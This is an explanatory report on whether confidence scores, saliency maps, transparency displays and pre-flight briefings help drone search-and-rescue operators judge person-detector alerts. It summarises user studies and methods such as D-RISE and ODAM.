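A low confidence score is useful only if the operator has something better to rely on. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose between it and a model's answer. In half of the conditions, they had to choose without seeing the model's answer. Some participants also saw the model's confidence score, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated.

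People who saw the scores used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level. Showing the scores therefore made reliance better calibrated, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy. On their own, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Participants rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so there was little to correct, and when it was low they relied on their own judgement, which was no better than the model's.

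Zhang and colleagues also tested charts showing how much each fact about the person contributed to the prediction. The charts did not improve calibration, but only nine participants saw them, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

Person detection may offer more room for improvement, since people and networks tend to make errors on different images. An operator who sees a low score for a partly hidden hiker may recognise a boot that the network gave little weight. If smoke obscures the image, a low score suggests that her own judgement may be unreliable too.

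### Learning what a score means

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a set of moving dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only clue. Participants who saw overconfident scores were right 55 per cent of the time in the first ten trials and 87 per cent in the last ten, by then as accurate as the group that saw unbiased scores. When high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

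Participants learned the correct answer immediately after each of 50 trials, and the meaning of the scores never changed. A drone operator seldom gets feedback like this, and a change in the weather can change what a score means. The scores in the experiment were also unusually informative. An ideal observer using them could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time.

An accurate number may not change what people do, either. Nizri and colleagues showed people forecasts of rain and loan repayment, and found that recalibrating the forecasts did not by itself make people's decisions follow them more closely. Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers to offset people's tendency to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. For example, a true 80 per cent might be shown as 90. But decisions that follow the forecasts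 more closely are not necessarily better, and an operator who learned from experience that "90" means 80 would start to discount it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

### When a score is worth showing

Teams should display a confidence score only if its accuracy has been measured in the conditions of the flight or similar ones. The score must also vary with the chance that the network is right. The icing aid's confidence separated good advice from bad much more sharply than the labels in the vehicle task did, which is the most likely reason it helped more. If nearly all of a detector's boxes score above 0.96, the scores do little to help an operator tell correct boxes from incorrect ones, even if the detector is calibrated.

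The operator also needs to read the score in the time she has. The students spent 10 to 12 seconds on each decision with nothing else to do, far longer than an operator watching six feeds can spend on each alert. Two or three categories are quicker to read than a decimal, but only if she knows what they mean, as the students did. A label such as "Right about 4 times in 10 in snow" would be clearer than "somewhat confident".

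A badly calibrated score can still help the operator decide where to look first. If she has time to open only 60 of the 100 alerts in the invented snow example, choosing those scored 0.9 would find 24 real people, compared with about 20 if she chose at random. But she might wrongly accept a detection because of its score. The students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of those labelled "highly confident". A detector that still displays 0.9 in snow, when most of its alerts are wrong, could make an operator less critical of them.

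## Does showing which part of the image the network used help?

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's output, usually as a coloured overlay with red for the strongest effect. (Some rescue research, such as *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024), uses the same term for a map of the ground that shows where people probably are.) If the strongest effect were on a smear on the lens rather than on the shape in the box, the operator would have a reason to doubt the detection. She couldn't get that reason from a confidence score, which doesn't show what in the image produced it.

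### Making a map by hiding parts of the frame

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced a method called D-RISE. It extends an earlier method for networks that give a whole picture one label, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko described in *RISE* (2018). D-RISE hides random parts of the frame and records whether the detection survives:

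1. Choose the detection to explain, which consists of a box and a class such as "person".
2. Divide the frame into a grid, typically 16 by 16, and hide each cell with a probability of one half. Soften the edges and shift the grid by a random amount.
3. Run the detector on the masked frame, which produces many candidate boxes.
4. Score how well each candidate matches the original detection, and keep the best score.
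5. Repeat with about 5,000 different masks.
6. Multiply each mask by its score and add them all up. A pixel ends up bright if the detection tended to survive when that pixel was visible.

The score in step 4 is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

match = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is again the shared area divided by the total area. Class similarity compares the two lists of class probabilities and is 1 if they have the same proportions. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and the formula omits it for detectors that don't compute it.

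For example, if one mask hides only a bush beside the supposed person, the best candidate might score 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. If another mask hides the person, the best candidate might score 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036. The first mask counts 19 times as much in the sum, so it adds far more brightness to the pixels it left visible. Over thousands of masks, the pixels that matter become brightest, and the rest end up about equally bright, apart from some random speckles.

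The D-RISE formula has a weakness that matters in aerial search. If a detector finds only people, the class similarity is always 1 because there is only one class. If the detector also has no objectness score, as with RetinaNet, the formula depends only on box overlap. A candidate that the detector rates as almost certainly background then counts as much as a confident one in the same place. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) tested D-RISE on pictures of many kinds of object and on pictures labelled only for people. The brightest point of the map fell inside the right box 82.6 per cent of the time in the first set and 1.5 per cent in the second. They attribute the difference to the missing class information, although the dense crowds in the second set may also have contributed. An engineer could add the confidence score to the formula, but a team that applies D-RISE unchanged to a person detector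 may get a meaningless map.

### Gradient maps

Gradient methods hide nothing. Inside a detector, the picture becomes a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. ODAM, Zhao and Chan's method, calculates how much the detection's score would change if each cell of each grid changed slightly. It smooths these gradients into weights w and combines them with the grid values A, cell by cell:

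map = positive part of (w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …)

A cell is bright if the pattern is present there and a little more of it would raise the score.

ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE took Zhao and Chan about three minutes per image. Petsiuk and colleagues report 70 to 170 seconds per image for D-RISE on a data-centre processor, so explaining 100 alerts in separate frames would take about two to five hours. However, gradient methods such as ODAM require access to the network's internal values, which a supplier may not provide.

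The two kinds of map also measure different things. Masking measures the effect of hiding large parts of the picture, but a frame with half its cells hidden is unlike anything in the training data. A gradient describes only very small changes, and can understate a region's importance if the score is already close to its maximum. Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient method, averages each gradient over the whole frame, so it tends to highlight every object of the same class. In a frame with six hikers, its map for one of them would probably highlight all six.

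### A rock on a hillside

Suppose the network labels something on a hillside as a person, but the operator sees a grey rock and opens a saliency map. The map's brightest area could be in one of three places.

- **On the object.** The detection depends on the shape's own pixels, so dirt elsewhere on the lens is an unlikely cause. The operator would see the same map for a person in a grey jacket and for a rock with a person's outline.
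- **On the shadow.** The network may have learned that people in its training images cast long shadows. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a standing person seen from directly above may be easier to recognise by the shadow than by the head and shoulders. The operator should check whether a rock of that height could cast it, preferably from a second angle.
- **On the image border.** Nothing there can be part of a person in the middle of the frame. The detection may depend on an artefact, such as a printed time or a dark lens edge that often accompanied people in the training images. She has good reason to doubt this detection and others from the same camera. A faint spot could be one of D-RISE's random speckles, though, so someone should repeat the calculation with new masks first.

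A map shows which pixels the score depended on, not whether the label is right. A false alarm about a rock usually depends on the rock, so the map can centre on the object even when the label is wrong. D-RISE makes this especially likely because it gives credit only to boxes in the original place, and hiding the object usually removes that box. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a detector labelled a fire hydrant as a bottle, and the map correctly highlighted the top of the hydrant, which resembles the top of a bottle.

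The invented search figures show how little such a map might help. A detection that only the network reports has a 9.1 per cent chance of being a person. Suppose the map is centred on the object for 95 per cent of correct detections and 90 per cent of false ones. A centred map raises the chance to 9.5 per cent, while a map centred elsewhere lowers it to about 5 per cent. An off-centre map is more informative, but it is rare, and even a 5 per cent chance can justify another look.

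A map might help in a more modest way by drawing the operator's eye to a detail. If one corner of the box is bright, she can enlarge that corner and may find a boot. Her own inspection then provides the evidence.

### People a few pixels wide and people without a box

Many people in aerial images are too small for these maps. If a map divides a 640-by-640-pixel frame into a 16-by-16 grid, each cell covers 40 by 40 pixels. A person 4 pixels wide and 12 high would fill 3 per cent of one cell, so the map could hardly separate the person from the shadow or the nearest bush.

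In *G-CAME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on more than 8,000 objects that each filled at most 0.5 per cent of the picture. Only 0.9 per cent of the total brightness of D-RISE's maps fell inside the object's box, compared with 18.4 per cent for objects of all sizes. A uniformly bright map would put up to 0.5 per cent inside a small object's box. A finer grid needs more masks, and the researchers warn that a much finer one can leave the detector unable to detect anything.

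Their own gradient method, G-CAME, put 26 per cent of the brightness inside the boxes of these tiny objects. This is partly by design, because G-CAME multiplies the map by a bell-shaped weight centred on the detection, which suppresses everything far from it. Its map for the rock on the hillside would therefore look clean even if the detection depended on the image border, which is the fault an operator would most want to see.

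When the network misses a person, there is no detection to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient methods then have no score to start from, but that D-RISE can use a box someone draws by hand. They drew one around a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They conclude that the detector had found useful features but lost the object at a later stage. If the map had highlighted nothing, the detector might never have learned the features. This can help an engineer after a flight, but it can't help an operator find a person whom both she and the network missed, because she wouldn't know where to draw the box.

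### Testing whether a map reflects the network

A map that looks convincing may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produced maps that were independent of both the model and its training data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in any picture without training. People who judge maps by eye may find such outlines persuasive because they coincide with objects.

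The usual check is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the 2018 failures may have come from the tasks rather than the methods. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the check on three detectors and four gradient methods. The result depended more on the detector than on the method. One detector passed with all four methods, while another produced checkerboard patterns that remained after randomisation with two of them. The test used only 15 images, but a team that changes its detector would be wise to repeat the check. D-RISE passed the check in Petsiuk and colleagues' own trial.

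*Faithfulness* tests are stricter. A researcher deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the detector's score falls. In Zhao and Chan's tests, ODAM and D-RISE performed about equally well and Grad-CAM much worse, but the tests covered only objects that the detector had located very accurately.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested maps for networks that judge whether a photograph is AI-generated. To pass, a map had to beat simple patterns that ignore the network, such as random noise or a blob in the centre. For a network that wrongly called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map did measurably better than a random one. For a better network, 12 of 17 maps passed on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated ones. If this holds for person detectors, maps would be least informative for a detector that hardly responds to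 the people in the picture, which is how detectors tend to fail in bad weather.

### A faithful map can still miss errors

The largest direct test of whether maps reveal individual errors comes from medicine. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the networks' positive findings were wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether the maps for wrong findings were less plausible.

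The maps mostly did not help separate correct findings from wrong ones. For one network, fewer than 3 per cent of the maps were less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, and the typical concentration was similar for correct and wrong findings. At the training hospital, the maps separated right from wrong about as well as chance. The networks' own confidence did better, though far from perfectly. Combining the maps with confidence improved error detection negligibly at best, and worsened it for one network in Hanoi. There, discarding the less confident half of that network's findings cut the share of false ones from 57 to 42 per cent, while discarding the half with the less plausible maps cut it only to 50 per cent. At the training hospital, keeping only the findings with more plausible maps slightly raised the share that were false.

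The Grad-CAM maps in this study passed the randomisation check, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They still failed to reveal errors, the same problem as with the rock on the hillside.

The measure was crude, however. It would count a map centred on the wrong lung as plausible, while a radiologist might notice the error. The study rules out a simple automatic alarm based on map position, but no radiologist used the maps to check findings, so they could still help a trained reader.

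### What user studies have measured

Many user studies ask people whether they like a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from three versions of an image classifier. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. Maps from an ordinary classifier averaged 2.02 for trust. Maps from a version trained to resist tampering, with an added smoothing step, averaged 3.14, and 58 per cent of the students found these the easiest to understand.

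But the smoothed version, whose clearer maps earned more trust, made about twice as many errors on ordinary pictures. It classified about 80 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for the ordinary version. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smoothed version withstood deliberate attacks far better, and the students may have rated pictures that both versions classified correctly.

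In two other studies, people did tend to prefer maps from the more accurate detector. Petsiuk and colleagues asked 32 online workers to compare D-RISE maps from a strong and a weak detector. The workers judged the strong detector's map better in 50 per cent of responses and the weak detector's map better in 27 per cent. Zhao and Chan found a smaller difference, 38 against 29 per cent. Both studies used only objects that both detectors had found correctly, so neither tested whether a map helps people notice a mistake.

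A few experiments had right and wrong answers but tested only whether people could tell which object a map referred to. Zhao and Chan asked people which person in a crowd a map referred to. Participants were right 94 per cent of the time with ODAM, 61 per cent with D-RISE and 14 per cent with Grad-CAM. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants to choose which of two objects a map pointed to. An operator could read a map perfectly and still believe the network when it mistakes a rock for a person.

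The closest evidence on decisions is a randomised study of clinicians cited by Chapagai and colleagues. A systematically biased model made the clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset that harm.

None of these studies tested drone operators or measured what people decide about aerial images when they disagree with a detector. Papers on aerial detectors print heat maps, but often as illustrations. *SFFNet* (2026), for example, uses them to argue that its detector concentrates on objects. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people accept or reject a classifier's labels on 160 pictures, many blurred and cropped, while varying how the screen displayed confidence. A researcher could easily adapt this experiment to aerial detections, ask for a first answer without the network, and compare RAIR and RSR with and without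 heat maps.

### Maps in the hands of developers

The case for maps is stronger for developers and trained analysts, who can study hundreds of them without time pressure and look for patterns. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged a detector's maps for each class and found a bright area above sinks. The detector had learned to use the tap, which the training labels did not count as part of the sink. They also cite researchers who grouped a classifier's maps and found that it relied on a watermark in a standard image collection.

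Planted faults are a firmer test because the right answer is known. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images with a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant where there was none, and the map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright corner, which could have alerted a developer who didn't know about the dots. In a similar exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier was 98 per cent accurate on pictures with a planted corner marker and 63 per cent accurate without it. The brightest point of Grad-CAM's map was in that corner in every marked picture and in 92 per cent of the unmarked ones.

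These faults were unusually easy to find because each was a small mark in a predictable place. Kuturin and colleagues' first network for spotting AI-generated photographs had a different kind of fault. It scored 0.9999 out of 1, largely because the real and generated pictures had come in different file formats. The team exposed the fault by saving the generated pictures in the format of the real ones, which lowered the score to 0.7254. Compression affects the whole frame, so a map has no particular region to mark. Haze, low light and altitude, which are major causes of failure in aerial detectors, also affect the whole frame. Testing the detector on altered images, as *AegisBench* did, is a more direct way to find such weaknesses.

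Heat maps may also add little to what developers already know. *AD-Det* (2025) compares heat maps from several layers of a network and finds that the layer with the finest resolution contributes most to detecting small objects. It then builds a detector for drone images around such a layer, but acknowledges that detecting small objects was already known to depend on high resolution.

An analyst who suspects a fault should therefore compare maps of false alarms with maps of correct detections. If the brightest area lies on the shadow in 60 of 100 false alarms about rocks and in 55 of 100 correct detections of people, shadows don't explain the errors. If it lies there in only 10 of the correct detections, they might. The analyst can then edit the shadows out of the pictures and run the detector again. If the false alarms disappear and the correct detections remain, the team has found a fault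 that it can try to fix with new training images.

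## Do stated reasons, predictions and comparisons help?

A heat map marks a region, but the operator must work out why it mattered. Drone software can also display its reasons in words or figures, predict an action's outcome, or compare its choice with an alternative. Most experiments on such displays concern planning decisions, such as which vehicle to send, so their results may not apply to a network that finds people in pictures.

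### Intention, reason and expected result

Many of these displays follow the *situation-awareness transparency model*, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) summarises the model's three levels as the system's goals and proposed actions, the reasoning behind them, and the projected outcome with its uncertainty.

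Suppose that a search drone leaves its path. Its message to the operator might read as follows (the figures are invented):

- Level 1, what the system intends: "Leaving strip 4 to circle a point 60 metres east. Back in two minutes."
- Level 2, why: "Detection scored 0.55, between the two thresholds, so the search rules call for a second scan. Wind and battery are within limits."
- Level 3, what it expects to happen: "Second view in 40 seconds. The detour will use 4 per cent of the battery, which probably leaves too little for strip 6. Gusts could add a minute."

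"Intends" means only that the software has selected this action. From Level 1, the operator learns that the drone hasn't drifted off course. She can check the Level 2 reasons against the wind gauge and the battery reading, and with Level 3 she can cancel the detour if strip 6 matters more. But no level explains why the shape scored 0.55.

Designers don't always agree on what belongs at each level. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that an earlier review found experimenters had interpreted the model differently, which may partly explain their differing results.

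### Plan A or Plan B

Gegoff and colleagues used a version of the vehicle-selection task from the experiment on confidence labels. A program called the Recommender proposed one uncrewed vehicle as Plan A and another as Plan B, and participants had up to 60 seconds to choose. The importance of each factor, such as travel time or fuel use, varied between missions, and hazards on a vehicle's route could change its figures.

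One group had a basic display, which showed the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each factor. The other had a fuller display, which also showed which hazards the Recommender had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If a hazard adds 14 minutes to a journey but the Recommender adds only 10, a participant with the basic display sees a total that is four minutes too low and has to redo the sum to notice. With the fuller display, she can compare the 10 with the 14 on the map. The researchers equate the basic display with Levels 1 and 2 and the fuller one with all three, although the extra figures are arguably reasons rather than predictions.

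The 193 participants, students and other local people, each completed 120 missions. For half the participants, the Recommender gave both accurate information and the right plan in 65 per cent of missions, and for the other half in 90 per cent. Participants learned only that it was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable, but received feedback after every mission. They also had to judge whether its information was accurate, and accepting a right plan counted as correct only if they got that judgement right too.

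| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans correctly accepted | 88% | 94% |
| Wrong plans accepted (90% reliable Recommender) | 33% | 35% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

With the basic display, participants accepted fewer correct plans from the less reliable Recommender than from the more reliable one. With the fuller display, reliability made no significant difference. Seeing the calculation apparently let people recognise good advice from a source that was often wrong, which an operator needs to do when a detector has raised many false alarms.

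The fuller display did not protect people from bad advice. Its users accepted 24 per cent of the wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender and 35 per cent from the more reliable one. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the more reliable Recommender could give each person at most 12 wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable system less. But they didn't track eye movements, so they can't rule out that people looked at the figures and misunderstood them.

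Fewer wrong plans still go ahead with the more reliable system. If 10 plans in 100 are wrong and people accept 35 per cent of those, three or four wrong plans go ahead. If 35 are wrong and people accept 24 per cent, more than eight do. But an operator is less likely to catch any particular error from a system that rarely makes one, even when evidence of the error is on her screen.

### Letting people choose how much to see

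People might read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. In a third of the missions, the student saw a basic display, which showed only how important each factor was. In another third, the student saw a fuller display that included the calculations. In the remaining missions, the student chose between the two.

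Students chose the fuller display in only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it didn't make them wait longer. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Labelling a mission as high-risk made no significant difference, though the only thing at risk was part of a cash bonus.

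Choosing did not make people more accurate than either fixed display. In the first experiment, students accepted 88 per cent of right plans with the basic display, 92 per cent with the fuller one and 91 per cent when they could choose. A rough estimate from the published measure of bias towards agreement, which combines the acceptance rates for right and wrong plans, is that they accepted about 28 per cent of wrong plans with the basic display, 33 per cent with the fuller one and 31 per cent when they could choose. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in how often people rejected wrong plans.

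Choosing the display did not save effort either. In the first experiment, students rated missions as more demanding when they chose the display than when it was fixed. In the second, workload and decision time when students chose did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display, but students decided faster with the fixed fuller display than with the fixed basic one.

Self-selection can also miss a detector's mistakes. The supervisor will ask for reasons when a case looks hard, but the network can be confidently wrong about a picture that looks easy to her, and she would have no reason to ask about it.

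Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of their group's experiments with this task. On average, a fuller display helped people accept correct plans and decide faster, reduced their perceived workload, and raised their trust. It did not help them reject wrong plans, and it made them more inclined to agree in general. Their experiment that varied both the display and confidence labels showed the same pattern. Because all six experiments used similar tasks and mostly student participants, they are good evidence about this task but weaker evidence about others.

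Practice may also matter. In the second self-selection experiment, the fuller display had no measurable advantage in the first 50 missions. By the last 50, students with the fuller display were better at telling right plans from wrong ones than students with the basic display. A team that judged a new display by an operator's first hour might underestimate it.

### Reasons without a recommendation

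Some theorists blame the recommendation rather than the display. People might study the software's calculations more closely if it showed them without proposing a plan. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did half their missions with a recommendation and half without. They saw either no calculations, final scores alone, or scores with the adjustments for each hazard.

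Students picked the right vehicle in 85 per cent of missions without a recommendation and in 89 per cent with one. The recommendations were right in 82.5 per cent, so on average the students and the system did better together than either did alone. Students were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information without a recommendation (94 against 93 per cent), which supports the idea that people then look more closely, but this didn't lead to better choices. The extra information improved accuracy significantly only when students also had a recommendation, and accuracy then reached 91 per cent. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the benefit of the extra information with and without a recommendation, so this contrast is uncertain.

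Students took 14.2 seconds to decide with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with final scores only and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. A partial explanation may therefore be slower than none, and the 2023 experiment showed only that fuller displays save time over a partial one. Students given extra information also had to judge its accuracy, which probably took part of the extra time.

### Other tasks and other people

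The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments published up to January 2021, a little over half of them military. Its overall pattern depends on what people had to do:

- In six experiments, people responded to proposals. More transparent displays generally helped them accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, without adding to their workload. Response times went both ways.
- In five, people supervised a system and stepped in when necessary. Awareness and performance tended to improve.
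- In six, people only watched. The effects were unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

The review reports better results for transparency when proposals are wrong than the pooled Australian experiments do. The review counted the direction of each study's results because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently to pool. It is therefore a good guide to where transparency may help, but a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Participants in 12 of the 17 studies had no expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

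How a system presents its reasons also seems to matter. In one study in the review, a robot reported its perceptions and actions in text. When it added the purpose of each action, such as turning to avoid a collision, people's awareness did not improve and their workload rose, apparently because they had more to read. In other experiments, displaying drones' previous, present or projected flight paths improved awareness. The search drone in the example above might do better to draw its detour on the map and shade strip 6 than to send three lines of text, especially if several drones report at once.

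Separate displays can also distract people from the task. Licensed nuclear operators with extra screens showing what the plant-wide automation was doing detected fewer process deviations than operators without them.

### Choosing between two imperfect drones

*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system that explains the flights of simulated drones delivering supplies in the mountains. For each mission, the user decides which of two AI-controlled drones would do better. Neither drone is reliably better, since the risks depend on the terrain, the flight plan and the aim of the mission.

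COGLE gives three kinds of explanation. A "what" explanation compares in words what each drone does on the mission. A "why" explanation attributes the difference to the drones' competencies, which the researchers established by experimenting with altered conditions (counterfactuals). A "where" explanation marks risks on a map, such as an obstacle on the route that the user may have overlooked.

In a user study, participants received explanations after they had chosen a drone. The explanations were meant to teach them to work out for themselves which drone was better, but had only a small effect. This is not very surprising, because an explanation that comes after a decision can only help with later ones, and the next mission may combine different terrain, risks and goals. For example, knowing that one drone lost because of a ridge is little help in choosing a drone for a mission across a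 lake.

Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, though their study did not test this. The Plan A and Plan B experiments offer some support, because people in them saw the reasons before choosing and accepted more correct advice. But those experiments also suggest that showing an explanation earlier would not be enough to make people catch wrong advice.

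Regardless of timing, the "why" explanations have the advantage of resting on tests of what each drone did when conditions changed, so they would remain valid even if nobody could interpret the drone's software.

### A dashboard and a chat program

Nguyen and colleagues, whose chat program made people more likely to accept wrong verdicts about drone intrusions, also tested a dashboard that used the same evidence. The dashboard showed which measurements had contributed most to a verdict, how the probability of an attack changed as one measurement varied, and what would have had to differ for another verdict. Users could also change values to see the effect. In the chat version, a language model chose one of these tools for each question, ran it and summarised the result in sentences. The dashboard and chat groups therefore differed mainly in how they received the evidence, unless the summaries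 omitted or distorted something.

The published averages for agreement and accuracy are enough to estimate how many right and how many wrong verdicts people accepted, assuming that rejecting a wrong verdict always counted as a correct answer.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (estimate) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (estimate) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
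| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

With the chat program, participants' accuracy was barely above the 70 per cent they would have reached by approving every verdict without reading it. Accuracy was slightly higher with the dashboard, although participants rated the chat program a little more useful (4.10 against 3.90) and thought they understood the system a little better with it (3.78 against 3.68).

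Judging by RSR, dashboard users gave up more correct answers than people who saw only the verdict, but the estimates suggest that both groups ended up accepting equally many wrong verdicts. The groups' first answers may have differed, so it is unclear whether the dashboard made people worse at resisting wrong advice.

Chance could also easily account for the differences between the dashboard and the chat program, which were 3 points in accuracy and 0.18 in RSR. Each group had 19 people, individuals differed widely, and Nguyen and colleagues report only tests across all three groups, not a direct comparison of these two.

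The experiment gives a reason to doubt that fluent answers improve judgement, since their only clear advantage over the bare verdict was in getting people to accept correct verdicts. It doesn't prove that fluent answers are worse than charts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent account makes uncertainty less noticeable and discourages people from checking the data. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much anyone checked. A direct test would give some participants a fluent explanation with no relevant evidence. If they accepted as many verdicts as people given a genuine explanation, the wording alone would be responsible.

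### When a sentence describes the picture but not the network

A planner's criteria are part of its calculation. The Recommender compares travel time, fuel use and discoverability using weights set for each mission, so a display can show the numbers it used. If the calculation leaves out a storm, the display does too, and the explanation accurately describes a faulty calculation.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* develops this idea further by treating an explanation as a correction to a person's model of the situation where it differs from the planner's. If an operator thinks a valley is open to flights but the planner has a notice that closed it, she only needs to be told about the notice. The paper tests this approach with people in a mock search-and-rescue task, since a mathematical guarantee about an explanation does not show that it works in practice.

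An image network has no comparable list of criteria. It turns pixels into a score through a very large number of weights, none of which stands for "backpack" or "legs". Suppose a display adds the sentence "Person: upright figure with a backpack beside the path", which a separate language model wrote from the picture. The sentence describes what that model found in the picture, but the detector may have responded to something else, such as the shadow.

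Engineers can test this by editing the picture. Suppose the detector's score is 0.85, and it falls to 0.83 when they paint out the backpack but to 0.30 when they paint out the shadow. The sentence then describes the scene accurately but explains the score poorly. It might still be useful as a second opinion if the language model wasn't given the detector's label first, since a model that already has the label "person" may simply describe whatever fits it.

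A sentence based on an attribution method, such as a saliency map, can be wrong because the map doesn't reflect the network or because the sentence doesn't reflect the map. Nguyen and colleagues describe a check for the first problem in their own system, in which they replace the measurements that contributed most with other values from the training data and calculate how far the probability of the original verdict falls. They describe no such check for the chat program's sentences. Their system also works with named measurements, which are much easier to put into words than patches of pixels.

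Like a faithful map, a faithful sentence would show only what the score depended on, not whether the detection was right.

### Which findings carry over

The planning results apply fairly directly to what a drone does after a detection. An operator can check why it diverted, which threshold the score crossed and how much time or energy the detour will take, because the software calculates these from values it can display. The benefits in speed and workload are less certain to carry over, because the students made one decision at a time with all the information they needed on the screen.

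For the detection itself, the closest equivalent to showing the calculation is showing the evidence, such as an enlarged image with the thermal picture beside it. Like the fuller Plan A display, this lets the operator compare the claim with something else. But it doesn't provide a correct figure to compare with a wrong one, which is what made the Recommender's errors visible. Nobody has tested whether it would produce the same increase in how often operators accept correct advice.

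The failure to catch more wrong advice may matter more for detectors than it did for plans. A display that makes people agree with a system more often will raise accuracy if the system is usually right, as the Recommender and the intrusion detector were. But in the mountain searches by Gotovac and colleagues, only about 7 per cent of the network's boxes were right. If operators there accepted right and wrong detections at the rates estimated for the intrusion alerts, their accuracy would fall from about 33 per cent when shown only the verdict to 25 per cent with the chat program. They would accept about eight more false detections for every additional real person. A rescue team might gladly make that trade, but it could get a similar result by telling operators to accept more alerts.

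A generated sentence is safer when it directs the operator to part of the image than when it gives a reason for the network's output. If the sentence is "Possible boot at the lower left of the box", the operator can enlarge that area and look for a boot. If there isn't one, she knows the sentence was wrong. A sentence like "the network is confident because the shape resembles a person" gives her nothing to check.

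## Do known limits and timely warnings help more than explanations?

Instead of explaining each output, a team can tell operators before the flight where the network tends to fail, or use software that monitors operators' choices and warns them when they seem to rely on the network too much or too little.

### When a reason becomes an excuse

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used a task similar to aerial search. In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

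A student who sees an aid report a soldier on an empty slope may conclude that the aid is useless. If she knows what caused the mistake, she can treat it as understandable. That helps if the aid is good, but it can also lead her to excuse a bad one, because she can know why an error occurs without knowing how often.

Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts and 32 are correct, the same share as in earlier examples. Sixty alerts come from rocky ground, where 6 are correct, and 40 from meadow, where 26 are. An operator who hears that the detector "sometimes mistakes warm rocks for people" might excuse its false alarms and trust all its alerts more. She would do better to trust it more over meadow, where 65 per cent of its alerts are correct, and less over rocks, where 10 per cent are. A briefing that gave her those two percentages would make it easier to adjust her trust in this way.

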